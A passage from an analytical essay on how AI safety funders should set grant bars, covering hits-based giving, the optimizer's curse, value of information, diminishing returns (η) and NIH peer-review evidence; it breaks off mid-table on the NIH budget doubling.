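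The evidence for safety grants is much weaker. Investors eventually learn what a company sold for, but nobody has measured how much good even one safety grant did. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving says it expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of its impact. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 for it. Nine years later, Coefficient Giving published a list of AI safety successes that still gave no success rate.

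A wide spread of estimates doesn't prove that impact is heavy-tailed, because errors also spread estimates out. The three sets of guesses about one training programme differed 20,000-fold, although the programme has only one true value. Some heavy tail still seems likely, since a few organisations shape a young field far more than the rest, but a funder has no good way to tell whether α is 1.1 or 2.

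### Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky argued for accepting many failed grants if a few enormous successes could make up for them. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

He gave three reasons to expect the best grants to be risky. First, some of philanthropy's greatest successes began as long shots, including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they can back ideas that others can't because they don't have to please voters or make a profit. Third, venture capital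 already relies on risky bets for its best returns.

A funder therefore shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement. Evidence costs money to produce, so neglected ideas rarely have much. Karnofsky also wanted few people involved in each decision, because he thought a compromise among many people would rarely produce an extraordinary grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, which let one enthusiast fund a project, fit this view better than the Long-Term Future Fund's use of averages.

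The historical argument shows that such successes happen, but not how often, because Karnofsky started from famous successes. A fair test would include all the foundations that took similar risks and got nothing. His approach also makes a bad funder hard to identify, since a good one would also expect nine failures out of ten.

Coefficient Giving now describes the approach more cautiously. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs it can check, and its staff forecast each grant's chances and track how the forecasts turn out. It lists disappointments, such as gene-drive research that hasn't yet saved lives and pandemic policy advocacy that mostly failed to win funding. None of the examples is an AI safety grant. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it considers this a practical reason to sometimes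 prefer a safer grant.

### MATS as an example

MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, is a favourite example of a successful long shot. Students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started it as a side project, wanting a summer programme to prepare software engineers for safety careers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder made its first grant to the project, of $250,000, in 2019. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

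Larger grants followed as the programme grew. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for MATS in November 2021. According to its grant page, it then recommended about $1 million for the second cohort, and it put the third cohort's grant at about $2 million. The earlier $250,000 created the opportunity for these grants, but it was only about 7% of the money in the four rounds, so it would be wrong to credit it with everything MATS has done.

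This case shows that a small grant to inexperienced people can lead to a major institution, so a funder would be wrong to assume such projects have no chance. But one case is almost no evidence of the odds. If one in 50 similar grants leads to an institution like MATS, the funder spends $12.5 million on first grants for each such institution, compared with $125 million if one in 500 does.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the grant. At least one other funder backed MATS early on, and the students might have found $250,000 elsewhere or started a year later.

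### Why the best-looking grants disappoint

A funder looking for big successes will be drawn to applications with extremely high estimates of impact, but those estimates are also the most likely to be much too high. A simple model shows how much to discount them.

Suppose that true values are lognormal and that the errors in the estimates are too, independently of the values. On a scale of powers of ten, a typical grant scores 0, one that is 10 times as good scores 1, and one that is 100 times as good scores 2. Each estimate is then the true score plus an error. If s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is that of the errors, the best guess at a grant's true score is its estimated score multiplied by

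s² ÷ (s² + e²)

If the two spreads are equal, this weight is one half. A grant that looks 100 times as good as typical has an estimated score of 2, so the best guess at its true score is 1, and its median true value is 10 times typical. Half of the variation in the estimates comes from error, so on average half of any grant's lead in estimated score is also error. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

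The median differs from the expected value, though. The table shows what a grant that looks 100 times as good as typical is really worth, as a multiple of the typical grant. It assumes that about two thirds of true values are within a factor of 10 of typical.

| Two thirds of estimates are within | Median true value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| a factor of 3 of the truth | 43 | 70 |
| a factor of 10 | 10 | 38 |
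| a factor of 30 | 4 | 26 |
| a factor of 100 | 2.5 | 21 |

The expected value falls more slowly because the grant might still be one of the rare successes. In the second row, the grant has about an 8% chance of being at least as good as it looks, and those outcomes account for more than half of its expected value. It is equally likely to be worse than the typical grant. The average grant in this model is worth 14 times the typical one, so the expected value falls towards 14 as estimates get worse. If an estimate is pure guesswork, the funder should expect the value of an average grant, however high the estimate is.

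Comparing many applications makes the problem more visible. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one with a large upward error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a case in which every option is worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30. If the estimates were in powers of ten, the best-looking of 30 identical grants would look about 100 times as good as it was.

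The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the others. That result held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. If all are equally noisy, it only lowers the funder's expectations. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two halves were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing the best well-studied charity saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the charity with the highest estimate overall. After shrinkage, which multiplied the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, a well-studied charity ranked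 first 90% of the time. The choice between the two kinds was then right 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

That simulation used bell curves, in which enormous successes are very rare. If true values have a heavier tail, an extreme estimate is more likely to reflect a real success.

The shape of the distribution of true values determines whether the discount grows with how good a grant looks. In the lognormal model with equal spreads, a grant that looks 100 times as good as a typical one gets a tenfold discount, and one that looks 1,000 times as good gets a 32-fold discount. If true values instead follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, and two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 3 of the truth, the discount is about sixfold for any grant that looks far better than the minimum, whether 100 or 1,000 times better.

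Applying any of this requires knowing how wrong the estimates tend to be. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) could shrink estimates for public policies because they came with measured sampling errors, and it generally adjusted the noisiest estimates most. Estimates for safety grants have no measured sampling errors. Even GiveWell makes no general correction for the optimiser's curse, according to titotal. It does multiply the main estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because that estimate rests largely on one experiment.

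A safety funder can still apply a rough discount, which should be larger when the case for a proposal depends on a long chain of guesses. Applying no discount means assuming the estimates contain no error, which is the least plausible amount.

### What has to clear the bar

A funder should compare a grant's expected value after this discount with the bar, whatever the grant's chance of success. Suppose the bar is 3 units per million dollars. A $1 million grant with a 90% chance of yielding 3 units has an expected value of 2.7 units, so it falls below the bar. A grant of the same size with a 5% chance of yielding 100 units has an expected value of 5 units, so it clears the bar despite a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

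But if the true chance is 2%, the second grant is worth only 2 units and should fall below the bar too. Few grantmakers could tell 2% from 5% using their own record. Even a funder with a true success rate of 5% has a 28% chance of seeing at most one success in 50 grants.

A grant's expected value should also account for rare harms. If the grant with a 5% chance of yielding 100 units also has a 1% chance of doing 200 units of harm, its expected value falls from 5 to 3, which only just meets the bar. At a 2% chance of harm, it falls to 1. Venture capital is a poor guide because an investor can lose only the money invested. *Our grantmaking process* draws this contrast and says that the AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm. The fund's main worries are work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes dangerous AI look safe. A funder that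 examines potential benefits much more carefully than potential harms will systematically overrate ambitious projects.

### Paying to find out

A small grant can be worth making for what the funder learns from it. Suppose a student project has a 5% chance of becoming a programme that could use $10 million and yield 20 units per million, and will otherwise achieve nothing. Funding a $250,000 trial and the full programme together would cost $10.25 million for an expected 10 units. That is about 1 unit per million, far below a bar of 3.

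Now suppose the funder pays for the trial, learns whether the programme works, and continues only if it does. The full programme would yield 200 units, and the $10 million would have bought 30 units elsewhere, so success is worth a net 170 units. A 5% chance of success is worth 8.5 units, while the money for the trial would have bought 0.75 units elsewhere. The trial would be worth funding even if the chance of success were 1 in 200.

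The result depends on whether the funder can recognise success. If 10% of the failures look like successes after the trial, the net gain drops from about 7.8 units to 4.9. If 30% do, a project that looks successful after the trial has only a 15% chance of being a real success. The full programme is then worth slightly less than 3 units per million, so the funder should stop, and the money spent on the trial is wasted. Trials therefore suit projects with informative early results, such as a training programme whose fellows soon produce research that the funder can judge. They help less with a theory that nobody will be able to test for ten years.

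Robert Miles's videos are an example from AI safety. According to *Our grantmaking process*, other funders doubted at the time that this kind of communication could work, and the managers made the first grant partly to find out. They now consider it one of their better grants.

Heavy tails make it more attractive to examine additional projects, as *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) shows in a theoretical model of firms choosing among projects. Suppose projects are worth 3 units on average, and a funder that can pay for only one has already found one worth 30. If values follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, examining one more project at random improves the final choice by about 0.37 units on average. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the gain is about 0.0001. A funder that believes project values are heavy-tailed should therefore keep looking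 after finding a good one, provided that looking takes few resources.

### First grants and renewals

These arguments suggest a lower bar for first grants than for renewals. A first grant is usually small and gives the funder information, and the funder can stop if the results are poor. By the time of a renewal, the funder has already learned much of what it can from a trial, and the grantee usually asks for a larger grant.

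A grantee's good record can also lead funders to overestimate what the next dollar will do. The value of a larger grant to MATS depends on the hundredth place in a current cohort, which has little in common with the places its first five fellows filled.

On the other hand, first grants have the noisiest estimates and the largest pool of applicants, so the optimiser's curse is worst for them. A lower bar for first grants would let in many projects that look good mainly because of a chance overestimate. New grantees also take far more staff time per dollar at first, according to Coefficient Giving, though it thinks helping to create them can have more impact later. In 2026, some of its teams are mainly expanding support for existing grantees, while others are starting organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028.

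A single bar seems better than two, as long as the funder counts the value of information. The student project clears a bar of 3 without an exception because of what the funder might learn from the trial. The funder has less to learn from a renewal, so a renewal has to clear the same bar mostly through its direct results. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund works roughly this way, with one threshold for all grants and information value among its criteria.

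A funder may find it hard to stop funding a project after the first grant, because by then it knows the grantees and people's jobs depend on the renewal. If it renews nearly every first grant regardless of the results, the first grants don't serve as trials, and it should judge the student project as a $10.25 million grant worth about 1 unit per million dollars.

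## Estimating how fast returns fall as spending grows

When a funder's budget grows, it can lower its bar, and how far depends on how quickly the marginal grant gets worse as spending rises. Most models describe this with one number, η, the rate of decline. They make marginal value proportional to total spending to the power −η, so that

new bar ÷ old bar = (new spending ÷ old spending)^−η

The halving rule in earlier examples is the case where η is 1.

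| η | Bar after spending doubles | Bar after spending rises tenfold | Total good after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% of the old bar | 56% | 5.6 times as much |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | 59% | 18% | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | Each doubling adds the same amount |

Economists call the case in the last row logarithmic returns. In the $5 million example, the bar was 5 units per million dollars, and the newsletter fell short at 2. After a tenfold rise in the budget, the bar would be 0.5 if η is 1 and 1.6 if η is 0.5. The newsletter would get its grant in either case. If η is 0.25, the bar would be 2.8 and the newsletter would still miss out.

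### The argument for logarithmic returns

The usual argument for setting η at 1 comes from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. It starts with a single problem of the kind discussed in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose solving the problem could cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, and the cost is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range. Spending the first $10 million gives a one-in-three chance of success. Another $90 million raises that to two in three, and the last third takes $900 million more. Each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points, so the chance of success added by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending.

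A field with many problems can show the same pattern even when everyone knows how hard each one is. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and all thirty are equally useful to solve. Each batch then does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that benefits are unrelated to difficulty, and that no single benefit is far larger than the rest. Returns are then roughly logarithmic whether researchers tackle the best problems first or the easiest. They fall more slowly if researchers work on every problem at once. In an example with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5. With 200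 problems the factor was 1.9, close to the 2 that logarithmic returns would give. The difference arises because effort concentrates on the few problems that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens much in practice, since work in a field usually raises new questions.

As evidence, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more. None of these is a record of grants.

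AI safety only partly fits the assumptions. If a few grants matter far more than the rest, as the previous section suggested, returns come in jumps. In that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the single-problem model, which still gives logarithmic returns in expectation. The argument also covers only problems that people have to solve once, and some safety work is repetitive. A laboratory that tests each new AI model for dangerous capabilities does a similar job every time, so its tenth test may be worth nearly as much as its first.

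The argument also concerns a field's total spending to date, whereas a funder sets a yearly budget. Suppose a field spent $4 billion in earlier years and spends $1 billion this year. Multiplying this year's budget by ten raises the total from $5 billion to $14 billion, so under logarithmic returns the last dollar is worth 36% as much as before, not 10%. But spending that much in one year may run into a shortage of people, which would make returns fall faster.

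### How heavy tails determine η

A funder that believes the value of grants follows a Pareto distribution has already committed itself to a value of η. The proof is in *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, whose title uses the economists' name for the power rule above. Suppose there are N possible grants of equal size and the worst is worth m per dollar. With a tail index of α, the number worth more than x is

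N × (m ÷ x)^α

A funder that ranks grants perfectly and sets its bar at x pays for exactly the grants above x, so its spending is proportional to the number of those grants, and therefore to x^(−α). Solving for x shows that the bar is proportional to spending to the power −1/α, so η = 1/α.

The grants above the bar also follow a Pareto distribution, with the same α and with the bar as its minimum. The average of a Pareto distribution is α ÷ (α − 1) times its minimum, so the average grant is that many times as good as the marginal one.

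| α | η | Bar after spending rises tenfold | Average grant ÷ marginal grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 56% of the old bar | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 22% | 3 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 12% | 11 |

Heavier tails in the distribution of grant value make returns fall faster, because the best grants are so far ahead of the next best. They also make a funder's average past results a worse guide to what it would achieve with more money.

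A commenter on the proof noticed that if η is 1 or more, the first dollar does infinite good. This problem doesn't arise with a real list of grants, because even the best grant does a finite amount of good. If the second-best grant is half as good as the best, the third is a third as good, and so on, then η is roughly 1, and the average of the first 1,000 grants is about 7.5 times as good as the 1,000th.

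In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt thought a Pareto distribution might suit research funding because there are so many mediocre projects to fund, "especially if you advertise that you're willing to pay for it". But if other donors have already funded the best opportunities, the remaining ones may be about equally good, and returns would then fall more slowly.

The proof also assumes that the funder can rank grants. A funder that chose at random would have an η of zero, because its early grants would be no better than its later ones. A slow decline in returns can therefore mean that a funder has plenty of good opportunities, or that it can't tell which ones are good.

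### Published estimates

The estimate with the most data behind it comes from global health. In 2021, Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's opportunities with an η of 0.375, which means that doubling spending lowers the funding bar by 23%. Open Philanthropy fitted the curve to GiveWell's projections of how much it could spend at different levels of cost-effectiveness, so even this estimate depends on forecasts.

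GiveWell's later numbers allow two rough checks. In 2025 its average grant was about twice as good as its bar, which implies an η of 0.5 if values follow a Pareto distribution, not far from Open Philanthropy's figure. But the extra grants GiveWell expected from cutting its bar by a quarter in 2026 would raise its spending by only about 22%, which implies an η of nearly 1.5. On the 2021 curve, the same cut would have more than doubled spending. GiveWell probably needs more than a year to find everything that clears a new bar, so returns appear to fall faster over one year than they would over five.

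Open Philanthropy had only a prior belief that returns to research and advocacy were roughly logarithmic. It expected these returns to fall faster than GiveWell's because research and advocacy depend more on particular people. It later described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking in general and cited Cotton-Barratt's model in support, so its default shouldn't count as evidence separate from the model.

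*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) compares how fast returns fall at two imaginary charities. The first $10 million for a charity that distributes bednets was worth 1,100 on Open Philanthropy's scale, and the next $10 million was worth 1,000. For a charity researching malaria treatments, the value fell from 2,000 to 500, because there might not be enough specialists to hire. Fitting the power rule to these numbers gives an η of about 0.07 for the bednets and 0.7 for the research.

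In the 2022 model of spending on AGI safety, the assumed diminishing returns to research correspond to an η of 0.7, and the modellers gave a range of 0.4 to 0.9. For spending on influence over AI developers, they used 0.8. These inputs describe how fast research and influence build up, not how much they improve the chance of a good outcome.

| Estimate | η | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's opportunities, 2021 | 0.375 | A curve fitted to projections |
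| GiveWell's average grant and bar, 2025 | 0.5 | GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, assuming a Pareto distribution |
| GiveWell's lower bar, 2026 | nearly 1.5 | Expected extra grants in one year |
| Berger and Favaloro's bednet charity | 0.07 | Invented example |
| Berger and Favaloro's research charity | 0.7 | Invented example |
| AGI safety research, 2022 model | 0.7 | The modellers' judgement |
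| Influence over AI developers, 2022 model | 0.8 | The modellers' judgement |
| Open Philanthropy on research and advocacy | about 1 | Judgement and theory |

Recent statements from funders add little to this. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), returns fall more slowly for GiveWell's programmes than for Coefficient's own global health grants, but Coefficient gave no value for η. It halved its global health bar, mainly because it expected more money in future years. A halved bar would correspond to twice the spending under logarithmic returns and more than six times on the 2021 curve.

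There is even less evidence on how fast returns fall in AI safety. The multiple of 2 to 5 that Coefficient Giving offered outside donors in 2025 compares two donors at one moment, so it doesn't show how much worse Good Ventures' marginal grant would become as its spending grew.

I judge an η between 0.5 and 1 to be reasonable for AI safety, since most of the work needs specialised people, as research and advocacy do in global health. If the field's budget rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the bar would fall to between a tenth and a third of its present level. The bar's present level is uncertain too. Even in global health, Open Philanthropy wasn't confident in 2021 that its bar was right to within a factor of 2.

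### What the 2023 tiers leave out

Open Philanthropy's ranking of its past grants doesn't contain enough information to estimate η, because the tiers put grants in order without measuring how much better one tier was than the next. For a fixed list of grants, Karnofsky's estimate that 55% of the money would still qualify means that the bar rose by 16% if η is 0.25 and by 82% if η is 1.

This estimate requires someone to measure how much better the marginal grant had become. If it was twice as good, η would be about 1.2, and if it was three times as good, about 1.8. Karnofsky couldn't say which was closer, but a funder could ask its staff to make this comparison the next time it moves its bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's curves already contain such comparisons for each applicant, although those are judgements too.

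### Whose spending counts

The total that determines the bar includes other donors' money. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations*, explain that GiveWell's other donors would cover many of its best programmes anyway, which leaves Open Philanthropy on a flatter part of the curve. GiveWell expected about $421 million from those donors in 2024, and Open Philanthropy was giving $100 million a year. If Open Philanthropy had doubled its giving, total funding would have risen by 19%. With an η of 0.375, the bar would have fallen by about 6%, compared with 23% if Open Philanthropy had been the only donor.

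Coefficient Giving provides more than half of AI safety's money, so doubling its budget would lower the bar more than doubling a smaller donor's would. If it raised its spending from $1 billion to $2 billion a year while other donors stayed at $850 million, the bar would fall to 65% of its old level under logarithmic returns. A donor who adds $1 million to the field can treat the bar as fixed.

### Where the power rule may fail

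Under the power rule, marginal value never reaches zero. A real field might instead have a limited number of good projects and nothing else worth funding. One reader of the 2022 spending model wondered whether funders were already paying for everything that seemed to do any good on balance. Funders have since increased their spending several times over, and Coefficient wrote in 2025 that there were many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past. The Long-Term Future Fund's sample applications also became less compelling gradually as the imagined budget grew. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in marginal value, but the sample only covered budgets up to $10 million for six months, and a drop might still occur at a much larger budget.

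Returns could turn negative without a sudden drop. Suppose the marginal $1 million produces 5 units of benefit and 1 unit of harm, perhaps by speeding up AI development, and the harm per dollar stays the same as spending grows. Under logarithmic returns, the benefit falls to 1 unit once spending has risen fivefold, and every grant after that does more harm than good. If η is 0.5, this happens only after a 25-fold rise. A funder that expects its budget to grow enormously therefore has more reason to worry about small harms.

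Returns may also rise at first in a new field. Its first researchers have nobody to learn from or to check their work, and a laboratory with half the equipment it needs may produce nothing. One forum commenter guessed that returns in AI safety might have increased over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Another, who had worked on estimates for the field, had assumed logarithmic returns only for about the first $3 billion. On Manifund's figures, funders committed about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026 alone, so the field is well past $100 million and close to or past $3 billion.

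Individual projects and new research areas can still be in the early phase, where returns are increasing. When the second tranche of a grant is worth more than the first, a funder should compare the whole amount with the bar rather than split the grant, because half the money might buy almost nothing.

### When the curve moves

Every calculation so far holds the list of possible grants fixed, so spending more moves a funder along the curve to worse grants. But the curve can also shift if people find more opportunities or if the existing ones become more valuable. In the Pareto model, doubling the number of opportunities at every level of quality has the same effect on the bar as halving spending. If spending rises tenfold while the number of opportunities triples at every level, the bar falls to 30% of its old level when η is 1, to 55% when it is 0.5, and to 74% when it is 0.25.

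GiveWell's list has grown in this way. Berger and Favaloro had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of programmes worth at least 8 times cash in 2022, and it was on track to find at least $600 million. With an η of 0.375, a list 40% longer at every level would raise the bar by about 13% at the same spending. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) considered a more extreme case in which GiveWell found $5 billion of opportunities instead of $500 million. He would have taken that as a sign that Open Philanthropy's other programmes would find more too, and thought the bar should then rise.

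Movement along the returns curve is hard to separate afterwards from a shift in the curve itself. Open Philanthropy's global health bar rose from about 1,100–1,200 in July 2022 to just over 2,000 a year later. It gave lower assets as one reason, but those assets were 40% below their 2021 level when it set the first bar and only a third below when it set the second. The other reasons were a smaller planned budget for global health, which moved it along the curve, and new programmes that had found better grants, which shifted the curve. Berger and Oehlsen don't say how much each contributed.

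According to Coefficient Giving, AI progress has attracted more qualified researchers to AI safety and increased political interest in it, both of which create new projects to fund. It has also given researchers better tools, for example for checking that software is secure, so each dollar can achieve more. If every dollar buys ten times as much research, the value of the marginal dollar changes by a factor of 10^(1 − η). This factor is 1 under logarithmic returns (η = 1), as in the earlier discussion of cheap AI labour, but 3.2 if η is 0.5. The same improvement in AI can therefore leave one funder's bar unchanged and more than triple another's, depending on their beliefs about η.

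Grants can also shift the curve by creating new opportunities to fund. In 2022 GiveWell recommended $14 million for the charity Evidence Action to look for programmes that nobody was running, and expected this to open up about $40 million a year of good opportunities by 2025. Training programmes and new organisations may do the same for AI safety, but only after a delay. If a budget triples in one year rather than over five, new opportunities have less time to develop, so the funder mostly moves along the existing curve.

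A funder that ignores growth in the stock of opportunities can badly misjudge η from its own history. Suppose returns are logarithmic and spending triples over several years while the stock of opportunities doubles. The bar then falls by only a third. If the funder assumes the stock stayed the same, it will calculate an η of 0.37 and predict that a sudden tenfold increase in spending would cut the bar to 43% of its current level. But the bar would fall to 10%, because new opportunities would have no time to appear.

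## What public research funding shows about grants near the cut-off

Nobody has measured how fast returns fall in AI safety, but researchers have measured what grants near the cut-off achieve in medicine. They studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In the years studied, committees of scientists scored the applications, and NIH's institutes funded them roughly in order of score until the money ran out. The score at which an institute stopped, called its payline, was an explicit funding bar, and NIH has records of the applicants on both sides of it.

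For NIH's main grant, the R01, about three reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9. The committee then discusses the stronger applications, and NIH converts its average score into a percentile. An application at the 5th percentile is among the best 5%. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reports that paylines, the funding cut-offs, seldom went beyond the 20th percentile and were near the 10th at some institutes. Of the R01s that institutes funded from 2003 to 2007, 13% had scored worse than the payline.

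### How well reviewers rank applications

In 2015, two economists compared the peer-review scores of 137,215 R01 grants with the publications and citations that followed. Among grants in the same field and year, a score one percentile point worse went with about 2% fewer citations. The difference was still 1.6% after they allowed for the applicant's publications, experience and institution, so the reviewers had noticed something beyond the applicant's record. Scores were best at predicting the biggest successes. A score ten percentile points worse went with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

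Fang and colleagues reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, the range where funding cut-offs usually fall, and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible percentile, 17% produced no citations.

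The two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each additional percentile point was still associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. Changes in paylines and citation habits over the years may explain part of that gap. But the full set of grants averaged 291 citations with a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 96 is hard to see when comparing two grants. A funder that makes thousands of grants benefits from the average difference, but one choosing between two applications near the line could do almost as well by choosing at random.

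Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick out the best 20% of applications and let a lottery choose which of those to fund, as a New Zealand health research programme has done. If NIH can fund half of the top 20%, the best-scoring half has an average percentile of 5 and a random half has an average of 10. At roughly 2% fewer citations per percentile point, the lottery would produce about 10% fewer citations than funding the best-scoring half. That could be worthwhile if it saved reviewers a lot of time.

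In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a simulation of NIH's process. They found no agreement among reviewers about which applications were better. According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how much they lowered the score for a given number of weaknesses.

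*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported that discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.08 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But agreement between panels was −0.05 after discussion, so a panel that reaches a consensus may have settled on a view that another panel would reject.

More reviewers would make scores more reliable, but a funder would need many. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 applications, about 26 per application. They estimated that averaging three reviewers' scores gives a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers. Reliability here is roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects consistent differences between applications.

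Both experiments used only applications that NIH had funded, or earlier versions of projects it later funded. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero* that this makes agreement look worse than it is across all applications. Suppose real differences between applications account for 60% of the variation in scores, and reviewers' errors for 40%. Among the strongest applications, the variation from real differences might be only a tenth as large, while the variation from errors stays the same. Real differences would then account for 6 parts in 46, or 13%. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability above 0.6, but their estimates often fell to zero when they looked only at the top applications.

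Reviewers can reject weak applications fairly reliably but struggle to rank strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

Choosing different reviewers may not help much either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other explained how much they disagreed. Most of the effects were small.

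### What a grant at the line achieves

A highly cited project might have gone ahead without the grant, so economists use a method called regression discontinuity to find out what the money adds. If the payline is 15, an applicant at 14.9 gets a grant and one at 15.1 doesn't, although they are almost equally good. If applicants just inside the line later do better than those just outside it, the grant is the likely reason.

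Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied NIH applicants near the funding cut-off from 1980 to 2000 and found that a grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the effect was larger for younger scientists. The median grant in Fang and colleagues' data supported six publications. The samples differ, so the ratio is rough, but a funder that counts every paper acknowledging its grants could overstate its effect several times over.

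The Jacob and Lefgren result probably understates what research money does for a whole field. Some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere, perhaps at the expense of other scientists. Counting only the grantee's papers also leaves out anything that other people do with the findings.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, studied whole research areas instead. Rigid rules in NIH's review process gave some areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The extra money led to more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, so at least some of the benefit went beyond the funded scientists.

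In 2025, the US administration proposed cutting NIH's budget from about $48 billion to $27 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Matt Clancy describes a newer study he wrote with three other economists while working at Open Philanthropy. They used old review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller NIH would have cut, then looked for links between those grants and drugs approved since 2000.

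MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 40 of 557 drugs had direct links to NIH grants, and 14 of those 40 had links to the lowest-ranked 40% of grants. That is 35%, close to those grants' share of all grants, though with only 40 drugs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The article also reports that 51% of all 557 drugs had a patent citing at least one paper from the lowest-ranked grants. This is weaker evidence that the grants mattered, because a patent can cite many papers, and most of them may not have been essential to the drug.

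An official estimate implies a steeper fall in returns. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cuts to NIH, FDA could slash drug approvals* (2025) reports that a permanent 10% cut in NIH funding would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%. The last tenth of the budget would therefore produce about 45% as many new drugs per dollar as the budget does on average.

Each of these results implies a rough value of η, the rate of decline.

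| Evidence | Comparison | Implied η |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links to drugs | The bottom 40% of grants had links to 35% of the drugs | 0.2 |
| Citations | Moving the payline from 10 to 20 doubles the number of grants and lowers the marginal grant's citations by about 19% | 0.3 |
| Official estimate | A 10% cut means 4.5% fewer new drugs | 0.6 |

None of these estimates is precise. The first rests on 14 drugs, the second treats citations as a measure of value, and the third comes from a 30-year forecast. Still, two of the three are below the range of 0.5 to 1 suggested earlier for AI safety. One likely reason is that NIH turns away many trained scientists with good projects, so the next grant is nearly as good as the last. Another is that reviewers can't rank strong applications well, which also makes returns fall more slowly. The low values are therefore weak evidence that returns would fall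 as slowly in a field with fewer trained people.

### When the NIH budget doubled

NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then almost stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen collected figures on what happened to applications for new R01 projects.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
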